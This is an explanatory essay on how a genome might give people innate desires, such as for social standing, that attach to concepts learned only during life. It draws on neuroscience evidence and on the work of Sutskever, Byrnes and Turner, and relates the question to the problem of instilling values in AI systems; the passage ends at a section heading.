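# How the genome could encode innate drives for concepts learned during life, and what this means for AI value learning

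## The question: how can a genome make us want what we have yet to learn about?

People want some things that their sense organs can detect, such as sugar and warmth. They also want things like respect, which no sense organ can detect and which a person can recognise only after much learning. How a genome could give rise to this second kind of desire is an open problem in neuroscience, and in recent years artificial intelligence (AI) researchers have begun to work on it too.

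In Dwarkesh Patel's interview *Ilya Sutskever*, published on 25 November 2025, the co-founder of OpenAI and Safe Superintelligence contrasted the desire for food that smells good with the desire for good standing in society. He argued that the first is easy to explain because a smell is a chemical and the nose has a sensor for it, so the genome only has to specify how to connect that sensor to the neurons that deliver reward. No sensor detects social standing, so the brain has to infer it from many pieces of information, a computation that occupies a large part of the brain. Sutskever nonetheless feels strongly that people are born caring about their standing, and he said he was "unaware of a good hypothesis" for how evolution managed this. He guessed that evolution picked out a fixed location in the brain, but immediately explained why that was probably false.

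He added two observations that make the puzzle harder. The social desires seem to have evolved recently, so they were apparently easy to evolve. They also seem very robust, since even people with serious mental and emotional disorders tend to care what others think of them. He gave these impressions in conversation, without data. If they are right, the genome must produce these desires through a mechanism that is both easy to evolve and hard to disrupt.

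A person's genome is complete at conception, but their concept of social standing forms years later, through experience. That concept is a pattern of activity among neurons whose role nobody could have predicted from the DNA. The desire for social standing has to attach to that pattern and not to the many others the brain learns. The question is what a genome could contain, before any of this learning, that would make the desire attach to the right pattern afterwards.

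Steven Byrnes, a former physicist who works on AI safety, gives the clearest worked example in *Symbol grounding & human social instincts*. An acquaintance called Rita says something about politics which implies that she thinks the listener is stupid. To understand the remark, the listener uses learned concepts of Rita, politics, grammar and how people hint at things. A particular set of neurons fires, and the remark hurts. If the genome wires those neurons to a circuit for hurt pride, we have to explain how genetic instructions could pick out neurons that came to represent Rita's opinion only after the two people met. If the brain learns the connection instead, it needs a signal that marks this moment as a snub and the previous one as harmless, and we still have to explain where that signal comes from.

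*The Ungrounded Alignment Problem* (Pickett, Nain and colleagues, 2024) states the question more formally. A learner receives a stream of observations *x*₁, *x*₂, *x*₃, …, each a long list of numbers from its sensors. A function φ maps each observation to one concept in a finite set Σ. The designer knows Σ and may know some general facts about the environment, but neither the designer nor the learner knows φ. The designer chooses a target sequence of concepts *t*₁ … *t*ₙ in advance. The learner must emit a built-in response whenever the last *n* observations map to that sequence under φ, and a null response at all other times. Nobody gives the learner labels or tells it when it is wrong.

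Pickett and colleagues' motivating example is a beaver that people had raised indoors since infancy. It built a "dam" out of household items, though nobody had taught it to. A circuit linking fixed visual patterns to fixed movements would not easily account for this, because the house had no branches or mud in it. The story is an anecdote, as they acknowledge, but it shows why a drive might need to refer to something as abstract as "stackable object". Their formal version of the problem is easier than the human case in one respect, because it assumes that the designer has the list of concepts and lacks only the mapping from sensations to concepts. Evolution could not have specified in advance much of what can wound a person's pride. Adam Marblestone, a neuroscientist by background who runs the research organisation Convergent Research, gave an example in Patel's later interview *Adam Marblestone*.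 He imagined the shame he would feel if the AI scientist Yann LeCun heard him explain LeCun's theory badly on a podcast, even though humans evolved without podcasts or LeCun.

### Genomes, brains and learning

Genes specify proteins, and other stretches of DNA control which cells make which proteins, and when. The mix of proteins in a neuron determines what type of cell it is. Proteins on its surface, together with chemical gradients in the surrounding tissue, guide its growing fibres towards partners of a particular type. A genome can therefore specify wiring rules, for instance that a certain type of cell in the eye should connect to a certain layer of the midbrain. Gary Marcus, in *Innateness, AlphaZero, and Artificial Intelligence* (2018), reports that over 90 per cent of human genes are active in the development of the brain, and that some of them allow it to assemble itself in part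 without any experience. But these rules don't describe the finished brain in detail. Quanta Magazine's *Why the Human Genome's Tangled Physicality May Confound AI* (2026) stresses that the genome is neither a blueprint nor an algorithm, though many biologists have pictured it as one or the other.

The argument involves three parts of the brain and one chemical messenger. The cortex is the folded outer sheet of the brain and probably holds most of a person's learned concepts. The hypothalamus is a small structure at the base of the brain that regulates bodily states. According to Byrnes, one group of its neurons responds to undernourishment by producing hunger, rewarding the cortex for getting food, and reducing fertility, growth and sensitivity to pain. The brainstem connects the brain to the spinal cord, controls reflexes and vital functions, and has its own simple visual system. Dopamine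 is a chemical messenger. Rises and falls in dopamine carry reward signals to the parts of the brain that learn, where they strengthen or weaken connections.

Machine learning researchers distinguish several ways a system can learn, and theories of the brain use these distinctions too. In self-supervised learning, a system predicts one part of its data from another, as a language model does when it predicts the next word. In supervised learning, an outside source supplies the correct answer, as when a spam filter trains on messages people have already sorted. In reinforcement learning, a system acts and receives only a score, as when a chess program learns from whether it won.

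The reward function is the rule that assigns the score. A value function is the learner's own estimate of how well things are going. Sutskever illustrates it with a chess player who loses a piece and immediately knows that something went wrong, long before the game ends. The value function is largely learned, but the reward function has to exist before learning starts, at least in rudimentary form, because the learner learns from it.

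A world model is the set of concepts that a brain or an AI uses to predict and plan. Byrnes describes the human world model as an unlabeled data structure, probably several gigabytes in size, that the brain builds from scratch within a lifetime, mainly by predicting sensory input. An innate drive is part of the reward function. It is a disposition, specified by the genome, to find some state rewarding or aversive without having learned to. The puzzle is how the reward function, which exists before the world model, can depend on concepts the brain learns later.

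In his talk *Challenges for Safe and Beneficial Brain Like AGI*, Byrnes points to countless neuroscience papers on how reward signals drive learning through dopamine, but far fewer on what the brain's reward function is. He asks what function, combined with a lifetime of experience, would produce a desire for revenge, a sense of fairness or a wish to hang out with the cool kids. The function could plausibly include "pain is bad" and "sweet tastes are good", but neither comes close to explaining why someone would want to hang out with the cool kids.

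### Innate concepts, innate desires and reliable development

Arguments about where social desires come from often conflate three claims. The first is that the *concept* of social approval is innate, meaning that it forms through genetic instruction, without learning. The second is that the *desire* for approval is innate, so people find approval rewarding without having learned to, however they acquire the concept. The third and weakest is that the desire *reliably develops* in nearly everyone who grows up in ordinary human surroundings, whether it is innate or learned.

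Researchers disagree about whether one can have an innate desire without an innate concept. In *Resolving the Debate on Innate Ideas*, Tooby, Cosmides and Barrett (2005) argue that one cannot. They start from David Hume's point that no statement of what ought to be follows from statements of what is. The value of an outcome to an animal is not a physical property of the world, so the senses can't detect it and no general-purpose learning procedure could extract it from sensory data. Evolution must therefore have built in some valuations, such as the knowledge that social approval is better than disapproval. They add that a valuation can guide behaviour only if it comes with some specification of what it applies to, and that this specification amounts to a concept, though perhaps a minimal one.

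Ellis and Solms take the opposite view in *Beyond Evolutionary Psychology*. They accept that emotional systems are innate but argue, on developmental and genetic grounds, that the neocortex, the part of the cortex responsible for higher cognition, can contain no innate cognitive modules. If they are right, people are born able to feel emotions but have to learn about most of the things that evoke them. Sutskever's puzzle is then much harder than if Tooby and colleagues are right and people have even a rudimentary innate concept of approval that the desire for approval can attach to.

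A preference can also develop reliably when the learner starts with neither the concept nor the desire. In the simulations in *Parallel development of social preferences in fish and machines* (2023), artificial fish learned only through general mechanisms (reinforcement learning and curiosity-driven learning). They came to group together and to prefer their own group to others, much as real fish do. Living fish may acquire the preference differently. But although curiosity was built into the simulated fish, nothing social was, so finding a social preference in every member of a species is not enough to show that the genome specifies it.

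The word "innate" is also ambiguous. Marcus cites a count of more than two dozen senses in which scientists have used it, and he uses it to mean "acquired independently of learning". Tooby and colleagues call a trait innate if it reliably develops across the species' normal range of environments, whether or not it is present at birth. If a study showed that children learn to want approval, that desire would not be innate in Marcus's sense but could still be innate in theirs. Sutskever's question is hard only in Marcus's sense, because a desire that people learn in the ordinary way needs nothing special from the genome beyond whatever simpler drives they learn it from.

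That alternative remains possible. Pickett and colleagues suggest that a small child might notice a link between social cues and being fed, and come to value the cues for the sake of the food. Tooby and colleagues complain that people who call a motive acquired seldom say how it was acquired or from what. The complaint is fair, but their argument does not settle this case. It shows that some core of valuations must be innate, and they acknowledge that the real debate is over how large that core has to be.

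Sutskever and Byrnes both count the wish for others' good opinion among the core innate drives. Sutskever was struck by how few exceptions there seem to be. Byrnes also regards the desire to feel liked or admired as universal across cultures, but he counts its variation in strength as evidence too, including its apparent near-absence in some psychopaths. He reasons that innate sensitivities, such as those to pain and hunger, vary in this way, whereas nearly everyone learns a useful trick like scratching an itch with a fingernail. He adds, from everyday observation rather than experiment, that people would often be more pleased to hear that a film star secretly admires them than that an obscure official does, even when the official could do more for them. This is harder to explain if people want admiration only for what it brings, though a habit learned in childhood can outlive its usefulness.

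### Why AI researchers took it up

Alignment research tries to make AI systems pursue the goals their designers intend. An engineer who wants an AI to value honesty, or the welfare of the people it deals with, faces a timing problem much like the genome's. The engineer writes the training signal before the AI has concepts of honesty and welfare, and nobody can predict where in the system those concepts will form or in what format. Evolution appears to have solved this problem in humans, at least roughly; Patel suggested to Sutskever that the hold that ancient emotions still have on modern people might count as a success of alignment. *NeuroAI for AI Safety* (2024), a survey of what neuroscience could contribute to AI safety, includes deciphering the brain's reward functions among its proposals. It traces adult reward functions back to the genome, through developmental programs that build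 basic reward circuits and experience that refines them. It is unclear whether engineers could copy this arrangement, since evolution had some tools that they lack, and they have others that it didn't.

Byrnes called the difficulty a "symbol grounding problem". The learned concepts are the symbols, and the innate circuits need to identify what a symbol means well enough to trigger the right reaction. Alex Turner's *Human values and biases are inaccessible to the genome* (2022) opens with a link to Byrnes's discussion and restates the problem from the designer's side. Turner, an alignment researcher, imagines engineers who want an AI to value trees but cannot know before training which of its circuits will encode "tree". He holds that the genome is in the same position with a person's thoughts of death, which he calls inaccessibility. He also lists whether you think someone is "higher-status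 than you" among the things the genome cannot directly detect. Pickett and colleagues, working in machine learning, arrived at a similar problem in 2024 and cite neither Byrnes nor Turner. Among other things, they hoped to build a module that would give a robot an innate drive to pick up trash, whatever sensors it had.

When Sutskever told Patel that he knew of no good hypothesis, alignment researchers had been discussing the question for at least three years, and Byrnes had proposed an answer in which brain circuits learn to predict innate reactions. Marblestone thinks this essentially answers Sutskever, but also calls it very speculative. Byrnes is more guarded about his own work, writing in his essay with the Rita example that he has no great, well-researched answers, only ideas of what an answer should look like.

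## How much of a concept is innate, and how much is learned

The puzzle is only as strong as the claim that people have to learn concepts such as social standing. Byrnes makes a strong version of this claim in *"Learning from scratch" in the brain*, part of his online series on brain-like AI. He proposes that more than 90 per cent of the human brain by volume "learns from scratch", meaning that these parts at first emit signals that help the animal no more often than chance would, and become useful only as a learning algorithm adjusts them within the animal's lifetime. An artificial neural network that starts with random connection strengths learns from scratch in this sense, and so does an empty flash drive, which holds nothing useful until someone writes data to it. The brain parts he means are the cortex, the cerebellum, the amygdala and the striatum, a structure deep in the forebrain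 that has a large role in learning from reward.

Byrnes holds that the cortex contains no useful patterns before learning starts. This differs from the old idea of the mind as a blank slate, because he thinks the genome still specifies the learning rules, the large-scale wiring, and how fast each region learns at each age. He would still count the cortex as learning from scratch if it ran 50,000 different learning algorithms in 50,000 places, though he doubts that it does. Such built-in structure can make some patterns far easier to learn than others.

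Learning from scratch does not always mean learning from the environment. Byrnes imagines a bird whose brainstem can innately recognize a good song but does not encode how to sing one. Every young bird would have to learn that by trial and error, yet the song would still count as innate. A circuit can also change with experience without learning any concepts. For example, a circuit in the mouse hypothalamus makes the animal more aggressive if it keeps winning fights, and Byrnes regards this as an innate circuit with a counter in it.

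Byrnes's evidence is mixed in quality. The cortex has a broadly similar structure throughout, yet it handles vision, language and planning, which makes sense if similar learning algorithms receive different data in different places. Another argument concerns granule cells, tiny neurons that number about 50 billion in the adult cerebellum. They seem to combine their inputs at random on a fine scale, and if they do, no later stage can use their output without first learning what it means. The best evidence for this randomness comes from fruit flies, because genetically identical flies have different connections in the corresponding cells. Byrnes is less sure about vertebrates. Most of his confidence comes from having assumed the hypothesis for years and found that it kept producing satisfying explanations, which is a weaker reason for anyone else to believe it. He finds it hard to tell whether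 neuroscientists agree with him, because few have asked which parts of the brain learn from scratch.

### What the size of the genome rules out

People often use a simple calculation to show that most of the brain's wiring cannot be innate. The human genome has about 3.1 billion base pairs. Each is one of four kinds, so it carries 2 bits, and the whole genome can hold about 6.2 billion bits, less than a gigabyte. The brain has roughly 86 billion neurons and 10¹⁴ synapses, the connections between them. Picking out one neuron among 86 billion takes log₂(8.6 × 10¹⁰), or about 36 bits. Listing the target of every synapse would therefore take 10¹⁴ × 36 = 3.6 × 10¹⁵ bits, nearly 600,000 times what the genome can hold.

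Zador (2019), in *A critique of pure learning and what artificial neural networks can learn from animal brains*, rounds the number of neurons up to 10¹¹ and gets 3.7 × 10¹⁵ bits to specify the brain's connections. *Lost in translation* allows only one bit per synapse, which is implausibly little, and the total is still more than 16,000 times the genome's capacity. Small animals don't have this problem. The roundworm *C. elegans* has 302 neurons, and its genome has ample room for a complete table of their connections.

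The calculation rules out a complete list of connections, but it does not rule out innate concepts. If 36 bits are enough to identify one neuron, 36,000 bits are enough to identify a thousand, using about six millionths of the genome's capacity. A few desires that each needed a pointer to a few neurons would fit easily. But nobody could say in advance what those neurons will come to represent, and a larger genome would not solve that problem.

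A wiring rule can also be much shorter than a list of the connections it produces. Zador gives the example "connect to your four nearest neighbours", which would wire up a grid of any size. He adds that genome size is not a fixed limit, since one lungfish has a genome more than 40 times as large as ours. He suspects that a small genome may even be an advantage, because it favours general rules over detailed ones.

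Zador draws a different conclusion from the calculation than Byrnes does. He thinks the genome's wiring rules account for most animal behaviour, because many animals are competent too early to have learned much. A colt walks within hours of birth, and a spider is born ready to hunt. Closely related species of deer mice dig burrows of different shapes, and pups raised by foster mothers of the other species still dig burrows shaped like those of their biological parents. Byrnes objects that Zador treats the brain as a single thing and never considers that the cortex might differ sharply from the brainstem. This is a good objection, because a colt could walk using circuits below the cortex while its cortex was still useless to it. Zador's examples show that a lot of behaviour is innate, but not that any concepts in the cortex are.

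### How much ability fits through a small genome

In *Encoding innate ability through a genomic bottleneck*, Shuvaev, Lachi and colleagues (2024), including Zador, tested Zador's idea on artificial networks. A large network, which stood in for the brain, learned to recognise handwritten digits. A much smaller network stood in for the genome. Each neuron in the large network had a ten-bit label, loosely modelled on the molecular tags that cells carry. The small network took the labels of two neurons and output the strength of the connection between them. The researchers trained the large network, fitted the small network to the resulting connections, and then used the small network to generate new connections for the large one. They repeated this cycle 500 times, then tested the large network with its generated connections before any further training.

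The large network had 636,010 adjustable numbers. A "genome" of 1,973 numbers, 322 times smaller, produced a network that recognised 94 per cent of new digits without training, compared with about 98 per cent after full training and 10 per cent by guessing. With a genome 1,038 times smaller than the large network, the figure was 79 per cent. When the researchers shuffled the generated connections, performance fell to chance, so the genome had encoded the arrangement of the connections as well as their typical strengths. On a harder task, recognising ten kinds of object in small colour photographs, 92-fold compression gave 76 per cent before training, compared with 89 per cent after full training. In the video game BeamRider, play remained nearly perfect at about 3,500-fold compression.

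In the photograph task, the compressed networks performed better at the start than networks with random initial connections, but improved no faster. The digit genome slightly slowed a network learning to recognise clothing. When the team switched from the photographs to pictures of house numbers, the first two layers of the network, which pick out simple visual features, helped with the new task. The last two layers, which are specific to the original categories, slowed learning.

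A compact genome can therefore specify a category like "seven", at least when the task stays the same from one generation to the next. But the experiment was easier than the human case because each of the ten output neurons had a fixed label and meaning from the start, so the small network always had a way to refer to the neuron for "seven". A newborn's brain has no neuron already reserved for Rita or for podcasts. A human brain would also need far more compression than the team tried. And their method copied what a network had learned in its lifetime back into its genome, which they acknowledge is biologically unrealistic, though they expect the overall effect to resemble Darwinian evolution.

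If innate and learned components can be mixed, we might ask which components evolution would make innate. *Not so Basic Instinct* (2026), a preprint that has not gone through peer review, models a behaviour as a chain of *N* steps that brings a benefit *B* only if the animal completes all of them. The genome supplies *m* of the steps and the animal learns each of the others with probability *q*, so it completes the chain with probability *q*ᴺ⁻ᵐ. A mutation that makes one more step innate will spread when

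*B* *q*ᴺ⁻ᵐ⁻¹ (1 − *q*) + *l*(*q*) > *g*

where *l*(*q*) is the cost of learning a step and *g* is the cost of encoding one in the genome. Suppose that three steps remain to be learned. If the animal has an even chance of learning each, the mutation doubles its chance of completing the chain, from one in eight to one in four. If it learns each step nine times in ten, the chance rises only from 73 to 81 per cent. The preprint concludes that evolution tends to fix components that are hard to learn and useful in many tasks, while leaving the links specific to one task open to learning. However, the model assumes that a single gene can make any step innate, whatever that step involves. In the case of a desire for social standing, whether any gene could do this is exactly what we want to know.

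### Two subsystems and their cell types

Byrnes's *Two subsystems: Learning & Steering* accounts for both extensive innate behaviour and a learning cortex by dividing the brain in two. The Learning Subsystem consists of the parts that learn from scratch, and the Steering Subsystem is the rest, mainly the hypothalamus and the brainstem. Byrnes compares the Steering Subsystem's contents to what programmers call business logic, such as the lines in tax software that attach a certain form if the customer lives in California or Texas. Such rules can't be derived from general principles, so somebody has to write them down. The genome's equivalents include rules for which muscles to contract to vomit and when to produce goosebumps.

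The Steering Subsystem also sends reward and other training signals to the Learning Subsystem. Byrnes uses this to explain why squirrels learn to bury nuts and people learn to seek status, although their cortices run roughly similar algorithms. His account differs from the discredited theory of a "reptilian brain" with newer layers on top, because he thinks the earliest vertebrates already had both subsystems. He also places the drives behind love and guilt in the Steering Subsystem, alongside hunger and pain.

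Each subsystem has its own sensory processing. Signals from the eyes, for example, go both to the visual cortex and to the brainstem's visual system, the superior colliculus. Byrnes argues that this duplication is necessary because the genome cannot specify in advance which neurons, if any, in a mouse's visual cortex will come to respond to the dark, expanding shape of a swooping bird. An innate escape reaction therefore has to rely on a detector in the brainstem. By the same reasoning, the Steering Subsystem has no representation of debt or popularity unless another mechanism provides one.

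Counts of cell types give this division some support. In 2023 Kimberly Siletti and colleagues published an atlas of the adult human brain, based on gene activity in more than three million cell nuclei. They sorted the nuclei into 461 clusters and 3,313 subclusters, according to the Allen Institute's *Whole Human Brain Taxonomy*. The tissue came from 106 locations in the brains of three men, plus one sample from a woman, Scientific American reported. Axios' *New brain map reveals thousands of cell types* (2023) reports that the brainstem and hypothalamus had many more types of neuron than the cortex. Siletti said the team had been "a bit surprised".

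The mouse brain shows a similar pattern. *A high-resolution transcriptomic and spatial atlas of cell types in the whole mouse brain* distinguishes 5,322 types. In *Cellular Scaling Laws in the Mammalian Brain*, a preprint that has not been peer-reviewed, Chen and Macosko (2026) compare the number of neurons in each region with the number of types. In the regions that learn, the number of types rises much more slowly than the number of neurons, because larger regions mostly contain more cells of the same types. In the steering regions, the number of types rises proportionally faster than the number of neurons. Chen and Macosko suggest that the human cortex could grow to twice the size of the chimpanzee's in about six million years because adding more cells of the same types requires little new design.

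An innate circuit would need its own cell types because the genome's wiring rules distinguish cells by type. For example, the genome might have to connect a detector of looming shapes to a circuit for running away, and a detector of bitter tastes to a circuit for spitting. If the two detectors consisted of identical cells, a rule based on surface molecules could not send their fibres to different places. Each detector therefore needs some distinguishing molecules, and a cell atlas will tend to count its cells as a separate type. In a circuit that learns, experience determines which connections become strong, so the same cell types can process faces in one place and grammar in another. Marblestone made this case to Patel and again in an essay for Asterisk, where he interprets the mouse data as a sign that much of evolution's innovation was in the steering regions. He nonetheless calls Byrnes's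 theory "far from validated in its details".

The number of cell types depends on how finely researchers divide them. *A brief history of somatostatin interneuron taxonomy* describes how the number of proposed types in one family of cortical neurons doubled or tripled from study to study. Comparisons between regions within one atlas are therefore safer than absolute numbers. Even these comparisons probably understate the variety in the deep regions, which are thinly sampled. For instance, *A marmoset brain cell census reveals regional specialization of cellular identities* covered only small portions of the hypothalamus and brainstem, where the mix of cells changes over short distances. Siletti's team also found some neurons that were specific to particular cortical areas, so the cortex is not perfectly uniform either.

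Even if the pattern is real, many of the cell types in the brainstem must serve functions such as breathing and swallowing. Their number shows that the genome specifies a great deal there, but not that it specifies a desire for status. Chen and Macosko cite a more suggestive finding: electrical stimulation of the hypothalamus has made patients feel shame. This implies that activity in the Steering Subsystem can produce shame, but it doesn't show what normally triggers that activity. Chen and Macosko are not independent supporters of the theory, because they thank Byrnes for inspiring the subsystem concept and helping with the writing. But the human atlas, which came from a different group, shows the same contrast between regions.

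### Evidence from infants and from monkeys that never saw a face

Many developmental psychologists think that infants start with more than learning algorithms. Elizabeth Spelke argues that they have "core knowledge", a small set of innate systems for representing things like objects, numbers and agents. Much of the evidence comes from measuring how long infants look at things. Within a few months of birth, they look longer at events that seem impossible, such as one solid object passing through another. In *The Origin of Concepts* (2009), Susan Carey accepts that there is an innate core but argues that children have to construct many later concepts that go beyond it, including the whole numbers. On her view, a mature concept can develop from something innate even if most of its content is learned.

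Ashley Thomas has extended the idea of core knowledge to social relationships in a target article for *Behavioral and Brain Sciences*. An understanding of social rank may also begin early. Lotte Thomsen and colleagues reported in 2011 that infants of about ten months look longer when the larger of two cartoon figures gives way to the smaller, which suggests that they expect the larger one to win. If that expectation is innate, it is the kind of minimal concept that Tooby and colleagues have in mind. A child would still have to learn almost everything that gives people status in an actual society.

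Byrnes replies that a three-month-old has already had about four million waking seconds to learn, and that learning may begin in the womb. He adds that even a useful unlearned behaviour could come from the brainstem. He is also wary of the experiments. Carey's book repeats the claim that newborns imitate an adult who sticks out their tongue, but newborns also stick out their tongues at flashing lights and bursts of music. This is a fair criticism of that finding, but the experiments on solid objects don't depend on it. His point about experience is harder to answer with human infants, because nobody can control everything they see.

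Yoichi Sugita (2008) raised infant macaques for 6 to 24 months without letting them see a face; their caretakers wore masks. When he then showed them pictures, they preferred looking at faces to other objects, and they could tell similar faces apart. For the next month, he let each monkey see only human faces or only monkey faces. Afterwards, they were good at telling apart faces of the kind they had seen but poor with the other kind.

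Michael Arcaro and colleagues (2017) also raised macaques without letting them see faces, but they scanned the animals' brains as well. Macaques normally develop patches of cortex that respond more strongly to faces than to other things. The deprived monkeys lacked these patches but had others that responded to hands, which they had seen every day. They also tended to look at hands, whereas other monkeys tend to look at faces.

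The two studies conflict over whether a monkey that has never seen a face will prefer to look at one. Both used few animals, and differences in upbringing or testing might explain the disagreement. Zador cites the preference for faces in deprived monkeys as a sign of innate mechanisms, and suggests that innate circuitry for processing faces provides a scaffold that particular faces later fill. Arcaro's scans, which are more direct evidence about the cortex, suggest that the scaffold itself may not form there unless the animal sees faces. A circuit outside the cortex could still produce an innate preference, which is one explanation for why newborn babies pay attention to faces. But faces have mattered to primates in every generation, so if the cortex has no innate representation of them, it probably has none of social standing either.

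### Does the word "innate" explain anything?

In a 1953 critique of Konrad Lorenz's theory of instinct, the psychologist Daniel Lehrman warned that calling a behaviour innate can stop research on how it develops. One of his examples was the pecking of newly hatched chicks, which seems to need no practice. Studies of embryos had suggested that the components of pecking develop inside the egg, where the heartbeat rocks the chick's head before the chick can move it. The same objection applies to Zador's example of deer mice. The fostering experiment shows that the difference in burrows does not come from the mothers that raise the pups, but it doesn't explain how a pup's brain develops to produce a long or short tunnel.

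That is a good reason to do more than call a behaviour innate, but the distinction between innate and learned is still useful. Fostering experiments show where a difference comes from, and so where to look for the mechanism. Shuvaev and colleagues say it is usually more useful to ask how innate and learned factors interact than whether a behaviour is innate. Their example is the rat's map of its surroundings. Neurons that respond to particular places appear when a pup first explores outside the nest, so the tendency to form a map is innate, but the map itself depends on where the pup has been.

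The distinction also leads Byrnes to ask questions about development. If the cortex does something useful, he assumes that it learned to do so within the animal's lifetime, then asks what signal it learned from and which part of the brain supplied that signal.

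## Why the genome cannot simply wire a desire to a concept

The simplest account of an innate desire for social standing is that the genome builds a circuit that delivers reward when a person thinks they are rising in others' esteem. This account is hard to defend if people have to learn what esteem is. Turner explained why in a July 2022 essay that alignment researchers have argued about ever since.

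### Turner's argument

Turner's engineers want an AI to value trees. They might write a rule that scores outcomes by the number of trees in the AI's world model, but they would have to write it before training, when they don't yet know where in the network the AI will represent trees.

People learn the concept of death, and the neurons that will represent it are not determined beforehand. Even the broad area that handles language varies from person to person. But to wire a circuit directly, the genome has to connect it to particular neurons, which it can specify only by features that exist when the wiring forms, such as cell type or position. Turner calls this a neural address. The concept of death has no predictable address before it is learned, so the genome cannot directly specify a circuit that fires when, and only when, someone thinks about death.

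Like Byrnes, Turner thinks the cortex probably starts with random connections, but he points out that the argument doesn't require this. A cortex with much innate structure could still store concepts learned later in unpredictable places.

The same reasoning applies to thoughts of one's family, of cheating on a partner, of a swindler who deserves punishment, or of a rival's higher rank. Turner extends it to biases such as the sunk cost fallacy, in which people persist with a failing project because of what they have already spent on it. He infers that no innate circuit detects sunk costs and produces the error. He also applies the reasoning to changes in concepts. Someone who learns that animals are made of cells still loves their dog, and Turner thinks the genome contains no routine that detects the change and reattaches the affection.

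Turner contrasts this with signals from the eye. Retinal ganglion cells, which carry the eye's output to the brain, form in predictable places, and what each one signals depends on its position in the retina, not on what the animal has learned. The genome could wire a detector of cute faces to these cells and connect the detector to reward. Turner doesn't object to such a circuit, because his argument concerns only signals that acquire their meaning through learning.

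Turner concludes that at least one of three things must be true: the genome overcomes inaccessibility by a method that engineers could also use, it does so by a method they cannot copy, or it cannot directly reach the vast majority of the concepts and thoughts that matter to people. He argues for the third. He adds that it would be enormous news for alignment if the genome had a method engineers could use, and equally if people developed their values without the genome having any such method. If people come to care about their families although nothing in the genome specifies the concept of family, then engineers may not need to specify concepts either. A mixture is also possible, in which the genome reaches a handful of concepts by some trick and the rest are learned. Several of Turner's readers believe roughly this.

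Turner at first gave less than a 4 per cent chance that evolution had produced a circuit that checks whether you are thinking about other people. After talking with the AI researcher Richard Ngo, he gave about an 8 per cent chance to a slightly different claim, that the genome accesses "several interesting mental events". In late August 2022 he lowered this to 3 per cent, partly because of Lehrman's critique of Lorenz. That seems a weak reason, since Lehrman showed that the word "innate" explains little but did not show any limit on what the genome can reach. In October 2024 Turner raised the figure to 30 per cent because machine learning researchers had found a way to control where in a network certain things are learned.

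### A fixed location in the cortex

The argument fails if learned concepts have predictable locations in the brain. On the Dwarkesh Podcast, Sutskever guessed that they do. Brain regions are in mostly the same places from person to person, so evolution might have hard-coded something like GPS coordinates and made us care about activity at those coordinates. As he said, the genome could encode this kind of instruction.

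Sutskever's explanation for why the cortex has regions is that its neurons communicate mostly with their neighbours, so the neurons that process speech have to sit close together. This doesn't explain why the speech region is in about the same place in most people. Part of the reason is that inputs reach the cortex at fixed points. Chemical gradients steer fibres carrying visual signals towards the back of the cortex and fibres carrying auditory signals towards the sides, and areas that do further work on vision or hearing tend to form nearby. Mriganka Sur's laboratory tested the role of input by rerouting fibres in newborn ferrets so that signals from the eyes reached the part of the cortex that normally handles hearing. That area developed cells tuned to the orientation of lines, much like those in the visual cortex.

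One of Turner's readers proposed a subtler version, in which the genome relies on the positions of concepts relative to one another. If you know the distance between every pair of towns in a country, you can redraw the map, though it may come out rotated or mirrored. Knowing the true positions of three towns that aren't in a line would correct this. Concepts close to the senses, such as something hot touching the elbow, would be the towns with known positions. If the genome also contained the typical distances between concepts, those distances could be used to predict where the more abstract ones would end up.

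This would require the distances between concepts in the cortex to be similar from person to person. But concepts are related in many ways at once, and the cortex is a folded sheet with only two dimensions to spread them over. Death resembles sleep in one respect, and illness, war and inheritance in others, so some of these will have to lie far from it. Which ones do may well depend on what a child learns first. The genome would also need a table of distances accurate enough to separate one abstract concept from the next, for people who grow up in very different societies.

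### People with one hemisphere

Sutskever rejected his own guess because some people have half their brain removed in childhood. He said these people still have all their brain regions, but the regions have moved into one hemisphere, so their locations cannot be fixed. Surgeons perform this operation, a hemispherectomy, to stop severe epilepsy. They remove either the whole diseased hemisphere or large parts of it, and in the second case they disconnect the rest.

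Kliemann, Adolphs and colleagues (2019), in *Intrinsic Functional Connectivity of the Brain*, scanned six adults who had undergone the operation as children. Areas of the cortex that belong to one network tend to become more and less active together even at rest, so the researchers looked for the usual networks by measuring these correlations. They compared the six with healthy people scanned on the same machine and with a reference sample of 1,482. The remaining hemisphere contained the usual networks, organised in the usual way, but with more communication between networks than in the controls.

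A second study by the same group, *Reorganization of the Social Brain* (Kliemann, Adolphs and colleagues, 2021), comes closer to social desires. It examined four adults, three of whom had lost the right hemisphere and one the left, at ages from 3 months to 20 years. The participants watched a short animated film that engages two networks, one involved in thinking about other people's beliefs and feelings and the other in thinking about their bodily states, such as pain. Both networks looked surprisingly typical compared with those of four matched controls and 33 people from an earlier study, but the underlying activity had reorganised differently in each participant. The four described some difficulties in everyday life, such as having few friends, but they made small talk and laughed at jokes, and none of them did consistently badly on tests of social and emotional processing.

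This is weaker evidence against a fixed location than Sutskever supposed. Most networks, including the social ones, normally occupy matching places in both hemispheres. A person who loses the right hemisphere still has the left half of each of these networks, which may not have moved. If the genome specified mirror-image locations, removing one hemisphere would leave the location in the other intact.

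Language is a better test because in most people it depends mainly on the left hemisphere. *Language after Hemispherotomy in Rasmussen Syndrome* (Varadkar and Tisdall, 2016) summarises a French study of six children who had surgery on the left, dominant hemisphere between the ages of 4 and 8. Their verbal comprehension returned to normal over the next 3 to 8 years, though they remained weak at tasks such as judging grammar and repeating words. The right hemisphere had evidently taken over much of their language processing. If the genome had tied a desire to a spot in the left hemisphere's language areas, the children would have lost that desire after the operation.

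Even the maps closest to the senses can move, which is a problem for the proposal about relative positions. Each hemisphere normally maps the opposite half of the visual field. *An evidence-based critical review of the mind-brain identity theory* cites the case of a person born with only one hemisphere, which had developed maps of both halves. Such moves may impair brain function. In *Functional Resilience of the Neural Visual Recognition System Post-Pediatric Occipitotemporal Resection*, patients who had lost visual areas on the left in childhood were worse at visual recognition overall, possibly because the right hemisphere had taken on functions it does not usually perform.

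Other patients show how stable the large networks can be. In a variant of the surgery, surgeons leave the diseased hemisphere in the skull but cut its connections to the rest of the brain. Bauer, Gauvry and colleagues (2026), in *Default-mode network activity is retained in the isolated hemisphere*, report that such a hemisphere still shows activity in the default-mode network, a set of areas most active when a person is not attending to the outside world. A conference abstract, *Intrinsic resting state functional connectivity in the isolated and connected hemisphere*, adds that areas within a network remain more strongly correlated with each other than with areas outside it, though the difference is smaller than normal. The broad layout can evidently persist without sensory input, but these findings don't show whether it could have formed without any.

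A fixed-location theory makes predictions about how much the patients wanted other people to think well of them, but none of these studies measured that. The patient who had surgery at 20 would also have acquired most social desires before the operation.

### People born blind

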